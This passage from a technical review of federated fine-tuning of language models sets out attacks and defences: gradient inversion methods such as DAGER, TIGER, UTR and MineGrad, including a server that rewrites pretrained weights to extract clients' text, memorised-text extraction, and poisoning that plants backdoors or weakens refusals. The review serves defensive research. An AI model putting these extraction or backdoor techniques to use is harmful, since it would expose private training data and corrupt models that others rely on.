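| 1 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
| 2 | 98.9 | 89.8 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
| 4 | 99.1 | 92.9 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 83.9 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

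DAGER scored between 86 and 94 without noise and zero whenever noise was added. TIGER's claim to recover more than 70 per cent at the highest noise level holds only for a single sequence. With eight sequences, the score was 19.4, and some of that overlap may come from common words.

On an encoder, the TIGER attack scored 60.3 for a batch of 16 sequences, while LAMP scored 23.3. With noise added at the lowest level, both attacks scored between 22 and 23.

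Rounding acts like noise too. When Kalikman and colleagues stored the gradients in BF16, a common 16-bit format, TIGER's score on the decoder fell only from 99.1 to 94.5, but DAGER's fell to zero. In its original experiments, DAGER had scored above 99 with 16-bit numbers. It seems unlikely that a poor reimplementation explains the difference, since three of the four researchers behind TIGER also worked on DAGER. The two studies used different models, and perhaps different 16-bit formats.

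### Whether LoRA hides the text

All the results so far assume that clients train the full weight matrices. With LoRA, the server receives gradients only for two thin matrices, A and B. A receives the layer's input, so its gradient again consists of mixtures of token vectors, but only r of them, where r is the rank.

In the two-token example, a rank of 1 would give the server a single mixture, such as (2, 1, 3). Neither token's vector is a multiple of this mixture, so both correct tokens fail the test. By contrast, when the number of tokens exceeds the hidden dimension, every token passes. To recover the batch, the server needs a rank at least equal to the number of tokens. It could pool the adapters for the query, key and value projections of one layer, which all receive the same inputs, but this would at most triple the number of tokens it could recover.

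Petrov and colleagues did recover text from LoRA updates, with scores of about 95 for batches of four reviews on Llama 3.1 8B. They used a rank of 256, which they describe as standard for Llama 2. In *MineGrad*, Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) put the usual range at 1 to 64 and found that DAGER performed much worse when the rank was below their sequence length of 16. DAGER could not handle a ten-word sentence with the rank-8 adapters described earlier.

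Petrov and colleagues also had to train the model for three epochs before attacking it, because A's gradient is zero at first. The first round is still not safe, because B's gradient is not zero and contains mixtures of the token vectors after A has compressed them to r numbers. The server has A, so it could compress every token in the vocabulary the same way and run the test on the compressed vectors, still subject to the limit set by the rank. Freezing A, as some LoRA variants do, would not rule this out.

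### Adapters that leak more

Some other add-ons are easier to attack. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies bottleneck adapters, small networks that compress a layer's output, apply an activation function and expand it again. These adapters have bias terms, so an honest-but-curious server can divide weight gradients by bias gradients, as in the attacks on fully connected layers. The paper's attack, UTR, uses an adapter placed directly after the token vectors to find which words the batch contained. It then assembles sentences, filters out ungrammatical ones, and checks the rest against the gradient of a later adapter.

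On the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, UTR scored 100 on all three sets of short texts, even with batches of 128. On GPT-2 Large, it scored 100 or close to it with batches of up to 32, but zero on both sets of film reviews with batches of 64.

UTR can recover at most as many tokens as the width of the adapter's bottleneck, and the main tests used very wide adapters. Their bottleneck width was half the hidden dimension d, so the two layers together had 2 × d × d/2 = d² weights, as many as a full d by d projection matrix. Federations use adapters to avoid sending that many weights. Recovery got worse as Chen and colleagues narrowed the bottleneck to d/8.

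Their comparison with DAGER is also unreliable. They say they had to rebuild DAGER because its code was not public, but Petrov and colleagues had published it. The DAGER scores they list for BERT are identical to those in the DAGER paper, where the server received full gradients. UTR does not apply directly to LoRA because LoRA has no activation function or bias between its two matrices.

Images are harder to attack this way because they have no vocabulary to test. Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, attacked a vision transformer, a model that cuts an image into patches and treats them much like tokens. With LoRA, reconstructions often had the patches in the wrong order, because the values that encode each patch's position were frozen and the server received no gradient for them. The researchers therefore had the server specify a model with extra trainable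 position values in every layer after the first.

These values raised reconstruction quality by 10.1 decibels on CIFAR-10 and by 7.8 decibels on photographs of faces, compared with the same attack without them. Both versions used a generator trained on similar images, so the generator alone does not explain the gain. However, the server also knew the labels, and the main tests used one image and one training step. Badiya and colleagues call their server honest but curious because it announces the design openly and does not harm accuracy. But it has more power than a server that only observes, because it chose the design that exposed the images.

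### A server that rewrites the pretrained model

MineGrad overcomes the rank limit by giving the server far more control. The server rewrites the weights of a pretrained model and sends it to clients, along with LoRA matrices of its choice. The clients then train normally.

The rewritten model marks each token by adding the values 100 and −100 at two places in its vector, which depend on the token's position in the sentence. Most of the layers pass the tokens through almost unchanged, and the last one averages them. The server sets A so that each column of B's gradient is a sum of all the tokens, each weighted by the product of its values at one pair of places. This product has a size of about 10,000 for the token marked at that pair, and at most about 1 for the others, because ordinary token values lie between −1 and 1. The column is therefore almost exactly a multiple of one token's vector,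 which the server rescales and looks up in the vocabulary.

An adapter of rank r reveals r tokens this way, and the server can target different positions in different layers, so rank-4 adapters in four layers are enough to recover a 16-token sentence. Sami and colleagues recovered single sentences perfectly or almost perfectly on three of the four encoder models they tested. They recovered 98 to 99.8 per cent of the tokens with batches of eight, and 42 to 52 per cent with batches of 64.

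The rewritten model is useless for its real task, but Sami and colleagues argue that this could go unnoticed because a phone trains in the background and the server needs only one round. Organisations that adapt a public model can protect themselves simply by downloading the weights from the developer, or by comparing a fingerprint of the server's copy with the published one, which would reveal any rewriting. The attack is more realistic when the company that runs the server also supplies its own pretrained model.

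| Attack | What the server does | What the clients train | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAGER* | Follows the protocol | Full weights, or LoRA | Tokens must not exceed the hidden dimension, or the LoRA rank |
| *SOMP* | Follows the protocol | Full weights | Recovery is approximate when much text is mixed |
| *TIGER* | Follows the protocol | Full weights | Noise combined with larger batches |
| UTR, by Chen and colleagues | Follows the protocol | Wide bottleneck adapters | Tokens must not exceed the adapter's width |
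| *Breaking the Privacy Promise* | Chooses a design that exposes positions, then follows the protocol | LoRA and position values in a vision transformer | Needs a generator for similar images |
| *MineGrad* | Rewrites the pretrained weights and the adapters | LoRA | Clients must accept a model that does not work |

None of these studies shows a server recovering text from ordinary low-rank LoRA updates while following the protocol. A low rank therefore gives some resistance to reconstruction, but no guarantee, and raising the rank to improve accuracy removes part of that resistance. The studies also do not test membership and property inference, which are easier than reconstruction.

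### What the finished model can repeat

An attacker can also recover training text from a language model without inspecting any updates, because the model can memorise passages and repeat them. The attacker gives the model the beginning of a text and checks whether it produces the rest. Every client receives the shared model, so any client can try to extract what the others contributed. If the federation releases the model, outsiders can try too.

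In 2025, Wenkai Guo and colleagues tested this in a federation of four clients that trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters for 60 rounds. When the model received the first 80 per cent of each text, the share it completed almost exactly rose from 0.4 to about 1.5 per cent. The result confirms that averaging four clients' updates does not prevent memorisation. However, the attacker must already have most of the text, so the attack is mainly useful to someone who holds a standard form and wants the details at the end.

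Bossy and colleagues reported in the same year that LoRA makes memorisation less likely. They planted repeated passages from clinical records in the data for a medical question-answering task, then checked whether Llama models could complete them. In the best case, federated training with LoRA reduced memorisation by a factor of ten compared with full fine-tuning, though planted passages may behave differently from naturally occurring text. This result is compatible with the previous finding, which concerns whether a federated model memorises at all rather than how much LoRA changes the amount.

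Of the two main protections, only differential privacy limits this kind of leak.

### Adding noise to an adapter

LoRA should make differential privacy easier because it trains fewer parameters, and the total noise grows with the square root of their number. A rank-8 adapter for a 4096 by 4096 matrix has 1/256 as many weights as the matrix, so it receives a sixteenth as much noise. At the level Google used for its keyboard models, 0.0054 per parameter, the noise would have a typical length of 22 for the full matrix and 1.4 for the adapter. Updates in that system were clipped to a length of at most 5, so the noise would exceed the largest possible update for the full matrix but not for the adapter.

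This comparison flatters LoRA somewhat, because the change to the model is the product BA, and multiplying also multiplies the noise. If N_A and N_B are the noise added to the two matrices, the model receives

(B + N_B)(A + N_A) = BA + B·N_A + N_B·A + N_B·N_A

Suppose A and B are single numbers, 0.5 and 0.2, so their product is 0.1. Adding noise of 0.1 to each gives 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, an error of 0.08. Adding noise of 0.2 to each gives 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, an error of 0.18. Doubling the noise more than doubles the error because the product of the two noise values quadruples, from 0.01 to 0.04.

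FFA-LoRA, which Sun and colleagues proposed in 2024, freezes A at its random starting values and trains only B. The error in the example is then proportional to the noise, at 0.05 or 0.10. Freezing A also halves the number of noisy parameters when the adapted matrix is square, but it limits the kinds of change the adapter can learn.

The number of clients matters more than either reduction. If each client hides all the data it holds, using ten organisations instead of 6,500 phones increases the noise 650-fold, and a factor of 16 does not make up for that. Organisations would more plausibly protect single records, as in the hospital example earlier.

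Kalikman and colleagues present TIGER as the first successful attack on federated learning defended by differential privacy, but they added noise without clipping the gradients or calculating a privacy guarantee. A client that clips each record's gradient to length 1, uses a noise multiplier of 1 and averages over eight records adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.125, which is 125 times the highest level in their table.

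They also measured how noise affects accuracy by fine-tuning Gemma on questions about invented facts. Accuracy hardly changed until the noise exceeded 0.01, then declined, and was close to random guessing at 1. A client could therefore add ten times as much noise as the attack was tested against without losing much accuracy, and nobody has shown that TIGER still works at that level. But the noise of 0.125 in the example above is in the range where accuracy was already falling.

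Chen and colleagues tested clipping and noise as defences against the UTR attack. In their results table, the attack succeeded about 100 per cent of the time at a noise multiplier of 0.01, at most 17 per cent at 1.5, and less than 2 per cent at 2, though their text gives lower thresholds. The formula used earlier puts the privacy loss per round at ρ = 5,000 for a multiplier of 0.01, which is no protection at all, and at 0.22 for 1.5. The attack therefore mostly failed at the noise levels that gave a meaningful privacy guarantee.

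Chen and colleagues add that noise strong enough to stop UTR made their model unusable. This cannot be true in general, since Google's keyboard models lost almost no accuracy at a noise multiplier of 7, with thousands of phones per round to average out the noise. In Chen and colleagues' test, the server is the attacker, yet it also adds the noise after receiving the updates. The results therefore apply only to an attacker who sees just the noisy total.

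Dropping small values from the update was a weaker defence. UTR still succeeded 60 to 65 per cent of the time when clients sent only the largest tenth of their gradient values, and about 25 per cent of the time when they sent only the largest hundredth.

### Secure aggregation for adapters

Secure aggregation takes much less computation when clients send adapters, because the server has shorter masks to regenerate if clients drop out. In the earlier test with 1,000 clients, 100,000 parameters and a tenth of the clients missing, the server spent most of its 181 seconds generating about 9 billion random numbers.

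If one of ten organisations drops out, the server regenerates nine shared masks and nine private ones. For the 3.41 million adapter parameters used in the *Safe-FedLLM* experiments, it would generate about 61 million random numbers, which would take roughly a second at the speed of the older test. For all 8 billion parameters of the underlying model, it would take about 48 minutes. Both times are estimates, not measurements on a language model.

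Adding up the clients' updates also makes reconstruction harder, because the limit on the number of tokens then applies to all the clients together. If ten clients each train all the weights of Llama 2 7B on 500 tokens, each client's gradient is well below the limit of 4,096 tokens, but the sum covers 5,000. With smaller batches, the sum would still expose the text, though not who wrote it. A malicious server could also still single out one client by sending the others a rigged model.

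LoRA restricts which rules for combining clients' adapters work with secure aggregation. The server cannot compute the average of the products from the sums of the A matrices and of the B matrices, and methods that stack the clients' adapters to avoid this error require the server to see each adapter separately. If all clients share a frozen A, the server needs only the sum of the B matrices.

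## Which gaps have the surveys identified, and which remain?

The conflict between secure aggregation and rules that require access to each client's adapter is a new form of the tension between privacy and robustness, to which Avent and colleagues devoted a section of their 2019 survey. The survey grew out of a workshop at Google that June, and they organised it by research problem, mostly with phones in mind. It has about 26 pages on privacy, 13 on attacks and failures, and 6 on fairness. They knew of no single work that addressed all the challenges of federated learning at once.

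Lyu and colleagues concentrated on attackers, dividing the field into privacy attacks and poisoning attacks, each with its defences. Their survey dates from 2020, but the revised version cites work from 2021, so some of the gaps it lists may be later additions. Their stated ultimate goal is a general-purpose defence that withstands many kinds of attack without making the model worse. They also list six aims that no existing work achieved together: fast convergence, good performance on new data, low communication, fault tolerance, privacy, and robustness to both poisoning and clients that contribute nothing.

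### What became of the early gaps

Researchers have largely closed one of these gaps. Lyu and colleagues objected that the best-known gradient inversion attacks worked on batches of at most eight examples and on untrained networks, whereas a real client usually makes at least one full pass over its data before sending anything. Tests by Guo and colleagues and by Valadi and colleagues have since covered trained networks, larger images and several local steps. The results for images were mostly reassuring, but attacks on language models were more effective than the early work suggested.

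Another gap concerns model size. According to Lyu and colleagues, the error of most robust rules grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so going from 5 million parameters to 8 billion would multiply it by 40. Adapters reduce the number of trained parameters to a few million, but that was still enough for the attack on refusals in the *Safe-FedLLM* experiments. Lyu and colleagues suggested that clients could share less, for example only the signs of their gradients or their models' predictions. But if clients share predictions, anyone who poisons the public dataset they label can plant a backdoor in all their models.

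Small federations still lack a satisfactory form of differential privacy. Hiding a client's whole dataset takes too much noise when there are only a few clients. Hiding single records limits membership inference, but Lyu and colleagues point out that it does not stop an attacker from inferring properties of a group of records.

### The surveys of 2025 and 2026

*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, from August 2025, is broader. It screened 2,002 papers and kept 217, partly by an impact score. Its main addition to the list of gaps is the combined attack, in which poisoning makes a privacy attack easier. A poisoned model can respond more strongly to honest clients' data, which makes their gradients easier to invert. A group of fake clients can also pull the model towards one user's data, which makes membership inference against that user easier. Researchers usually test poisoning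 and privacy attacks separately, so they would miss both effects.

As one remedy, the survey proposes encrypting a model's sensitive layers and leaving the others open to inspection. This may be difficult with language models, because the layer most useful for the server to inspect could be one that clients most need to hide. The probe in *Safe-FedLLM* detects malicious clients from the first layer's adapter, and *DAGER* starts recovering text from the first attention layer.

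The survey also compares 13 software frameworks and finds that only FedML has a full set of simulated attacks. Researchers who use the others have to write their own, which helps explain why their tests differ so much.

Raj P V and colleagues, writing in September 2026, reach a similar conclusion from the experiments. Most studies use a single non-IID split, usually a simple uneven mix of labels on an image dataset, even though the same defence can behave very differently on another split. They call for tests in which the split changes over time or combines several kinds of unevenness. They also want defences that adjust their thresholds as conditions change and that distinguish attacks from honest differences in data by looking for the cause. The theoretical limits described earlier suggest that no such defence can always succeed using only the updates.

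### How the surveys treat foundation models

The general surveys have little on foundation models. Lyu and colleagues do not include them among their research directions. The 2025 survey has one paragraph on them, which warns that generative models memorise data and that an attacker may shift the tone or politics of a model's answers instead of causing countable errors. Raj P V and colleagues list three future directions on quantum computing and none on foundation models.

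Jiang and colleagues, who cover federated language models specifically, compared nine earlier surveys of federated language or foundation models and marked five as having no relevant content on security. They add that existing surveys mostly cite work on either federated learning or language models alone, because few studies of the combination existed. A reader of those surveys could easily assume that the old attacks and defences carry over, although few researchers had tested this.

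Jiang and colleagues also make assumptions of this kind. They state in their introduction that text is harder to reconstruct than other data because words are discrete, and that poisoning a language model requires more sophisticated strategies. *DAGER* had already shown the opposite for text in 2024, and the attack on refusals needs no sophisticated strategy. The 2024 position paper by Li and Wang did not test the old defences either, and the evidence comes from the experimental papers.

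### The gaps and their present state

The table gives the main gaps, with the surveys that named them and the later work that bears on them.

| Gap | Named by | What later work supplies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| One defence against many attacks, with no loss of accuracy | Lyu and colleagues, 2020 | FLAME and EnCAgg combine several checks, but need an honest majority or known honest clients | Open |
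| Combined attacks | *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, 2025 | Single examples; Blades and BackFed test only poisoning | Open |
| Strongly non-IID data | Avent and colleagues, 2019; Raj P V and colleagues, 2026 | Mixing similar updates reduces the error; proofs show that some error is unavoidable | Partly closed, with a proven limit |
| Robustness together with privacy | Avent and colleagues, 2019; Lyu and colleagues, 2020 | Proofs that hidden updates are bounded, sealed hardware, rules computed under encryption | Partly closed, at a high cost or with extra trust |
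| Common benchmarks | *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, 2025; Raj P V and colleagues, 2026 | Blades, BackFed and TFLlib | Partly closed, mainly for small models |
| Adaptive attackers | *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, 2025 | A modified attack that defeated SignGuard; a few tests by the designers of defences | Mostly open |
| Evidence from deployments | Lyu and colleagues, 2020; *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, 2025 | Privacy and accuracy figures from Gboard; only estimates of how many clients an attacker could control | Partly closed for privacy, open for poisoning |
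| Fairness to unusual clients | Avent and colleagues, 2019, as part of a wider chapter on bias | Objectives that favour badly served clients; personal models | Partly closed |
| Removing a poisoned client's influence | Jiang and colleagues, 2025, as deletion of private data | Replaying stored updates, as in FedRecover | Mostly open |

### Where the surveys disagree

The surveys disagree about how serious poisoning is. Lyu and colleagues accept the argument in *Back to the Drawing Board* and conclude that poisoning is likely only in exceptional federations of businesses, where some members have a strong motive to cheat. They describe bad data as completely ineffective in federations of institutions, although the test behind that claim, as noted earlier, provides little evidence about a federation of ten. The 2025 survey, by contrast, lists poisoning as a common attack on text prediction, the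 application for which the critics consider it least practical.

The surveys also use "fairness" for different problems. Lyu and colleagues mainly mean fairness between contributors, since a free-rider who sends made-up updates receives the same model as everyone else. The 2025 survey focuses more on attackers who deliberately make a model worse for a racial minority or another group. Avent and colleagues include bias from the system itself, which can arise because some people's phones are rarely available for training. A defence can improve one kind of fairness and worsen another. For example, dropping clients whose updates look useless may remove free-riders, but also people with little data.

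Counting papers cannot settle any of these disagreements. The proportion of papers on backdoors measures researchers' interest, and selecting papers by impact favours results that are already well known. Surveys also repeat figures from papers with different set-ups. The 2025 survey quotes 99.72 per cent accuracy for a detector of radio jamming and a 70 per cent saving for a blockchain system, but an operator cannot use these figures to compare the two or predict how either would perform elsewhere. Only new experiments can reveal some errors, as BackFed's did for split triggers.

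The surveys' claims about coverage need checking. The 2025 survey states that only one of 16 surveys covers both privacy and security, but its comparison table marks five earlier surveys as fully covering attacks and defences for both.

### Fairness to clients with unusual data

A robust rule can be unintentionally unfair to a client. In the earlier example, five honest hospitals sent 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6. Suppose each number is the parameter value that best suits that hospital's patients, and each hospital's loss is the squared distance between the shared value and its own value. The table shows the results under different rules.

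| Rule | Shared value | Loss at each of the four similar hospitals | Loss at the fifth hospital | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 0 | 25 | 5 |
| Norm clipping at length 2 | 1.2 | 0.04 | 23.04 | 4.64 |
| Plain mean | 2 | 1 | 16 | 4 |
| Minimise the sum of squared losses | 2.93 | 3.7 | 9.4 | 4.9 |
| Minimise the largest loss | 3.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 |

The median serves four hospitals perfectly and fails the fifth. The last two rows come from methods designed for fairness. In 2019, Mohri, Sivek and Suresh proposed training for the worst mixture of clients, which in this example means minimising the largest loss. Tian Li and colleagues proposed a compromise in the same year. Their server minimises

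Σₖ Fₖ^(q+1)

where Fₖ is client k's loss. With q = 0 this is the ordinary sum, and a larger q gives more weight to clients with high losses. The fourth row uses q = 1.

These methods give a malicious client more influence. If the fifth hospital is lying and asks for 100, the plain mean becomes 20.8, while the rule that minimises the largest loss moves the shared value to 50.5. Fair training gives the most weight to the client that the model serves worst, but a robust rule ignores that client because it looks like an attacker.

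An otherwise honest client may also have a reason to cheat. Raj P V and colleagues describe selfish clients that use partial model replacement to make the shared model fit their own data. The fifth hospital could send 26 to bring the plain mean to 6. It would do this to get a usable model, but the other four hospitals would each have a loss of 25.

Personal models avoid much of this conflict. In Ditto, which Tian Li and colleagues proposed in 2021, every client trains a model of its own alongside the shared one, with a penalty for moving away from it. In the example, the fifth hospital chooses the value v that minimises

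(v − 6)² + λ(v − 1)²

The solution is v = (6 + λ) / (1 + λ). With λ = 0.25, v is 5, and the hospital's loss falls from 25 to 1. The other hospitals' loss stays at zero because the server can still use the median for the shared model. A malicious client's personal model affects no other client.

The remedy works only for clients that have enough data to train on. It also leaves the shared model unchanged, so a sixth hospital with similar patients would start from a model that has learned nothing from the fifth. Another option is to group similar clients and train one model per group. Raj P V and colleagues note that this can confine an attack to one group, but the operator has more models to manage and may put clients in the wrong group.

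An operator who looks only at average accuracy can miss the problem. If nine clients get 90 per cent accuracy and the tenth gets 40, the average is still 85. Khan and colleagues' 2025 review therefore lists the lack of results for individual clients as a pitfall. Checking results for groups of people is harder, because the server needs to know who belongs to which group, and clients may have joined the federation to avoid disclosing that. The 2025 survey suggests methods such as FairFed, which adjusts each client's weight using measures of fairness. An attacker who can falsify those measures could influence the weights.

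### Removing a poisoned client's influence

Operators may identify a malicious client only after training has ended. Excluding it from future rounds does not remove its influence on the trained model. Federated unlearning tries to produce the model that the other clients would have trained without it.

The surveys mostly discuss unlearning as a matter of privacy. Lyu and colleagues list the right to erasure among the requirements of European data-protection law, but do not include unlearning in their research directions. Jiang and colleagues name unlearning as a future direction for clients who want their data deleted, and warn that deletion may make a language model forget other things. Raj P V and colleagues come closest to discussing repair after poisoning. They call for "self-healing" systems that isolate the damaged part of a model and recover automatically, but do not specify how these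 would work.

Subtracting a malicious client's updates, the obvious way to remove their effect, fails because the honest clients trained on a model that those updates had already changed. Suppose the best value of a parameter for the honest clients is 1, and their combined update moves it half of the remaining distance each round. Starting from 0, three rounds give 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. If a malicious client adds 2 in the first round and then leaves, the values are 2.5, 1.75 and 1.375. Subtracting 2 at the end gives −0.625, which is further from 0.875 than the poisoned value was. The honest clients had already undone 1.5 of the 2, so subtracting the full 2 removes that 1.5 a second time.

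Retraining without the client avoids this error, but all the other clients have to take part again. The server can save some work by restarting from the last model before the client's first round, if one exists. In a federation of 100 clients with ten drawn per round, the chance that a given client has not yet taken part is 35 per cent after ten rounds and 0.5 per cent after 50. If every organisation in a small federation takes part in every round, the only model unaffected by the client is the starting model.

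Other methods reuse old updates. In FedEraser, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2021, the server keeps every client's past updates. The remaining clients train briefly, and the server takes the direction of each correction from this new training and its length from the stored update. FedRecover is similar, but in the re-test described earlier, it worked much less well on harder data than on MNIST and depended on identifying the malicious clients correctly.

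In 2022, Wu, Zhu and Mitra proposed subtracting the client's updates and then repairing the damage by distillation, with the old model as the teacher. The teacher should pass on its ordinary behaviour but not the backdoor, because the training inputs don't contain the trigger. This may be less reliable if the trigger is a natural feature, such as a green car, that the inputs could contain by chance.

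The 2025 survey also mentions FL-WBC, a defence in which clients perturb the parts of the model where an attack's effects persist. It doesn't require identifying the attacker first, but it reduces the damage rather than restoring the model that honest training would have produced.

Methods that store individual updates conflict with privacy. Secure aggregation prevents the server from keeping these updates, and without it, an intruder who obtained the stored updates could use gradient inversion to reconstruct clients' training data. Retraining and going back to an earlier model work with secure aggregation because they need only the combined models. Client-level differential privacy also helps by limiting each client's influence from the start, but the limit weakens quickly if attackers collude. With ε = 1, one client can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, but the bound for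 ten clients together is e¹⁰, or about 22,000 times.

It is also hard to tell whether unlearning has worked. Researchers can test whether a backdoor they planted has disappeared, but an operator who does not know the trigger cannot run that test. Comparing the repaired model with one retrained from scratch would give a better answer, but it requires the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid.

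With adapters, that work may be practical. Storing ten clients' updates over 100 rounds, at four bytes per parameter, would take about 14 GB for the adapters in *Safe-FedLLM*, compared with 32 TB for all 8 billion parameters. But the operator may not need to store them. Because the pretrained weights stay frozen, the operator can discard the adapter and train a new one without the malicious client, which in that experiment would mean repeating 100 rounds of ten local steps. This removes everything the client contributed, provided the operator has identified the right client and the damage was not already in the pretrained model.
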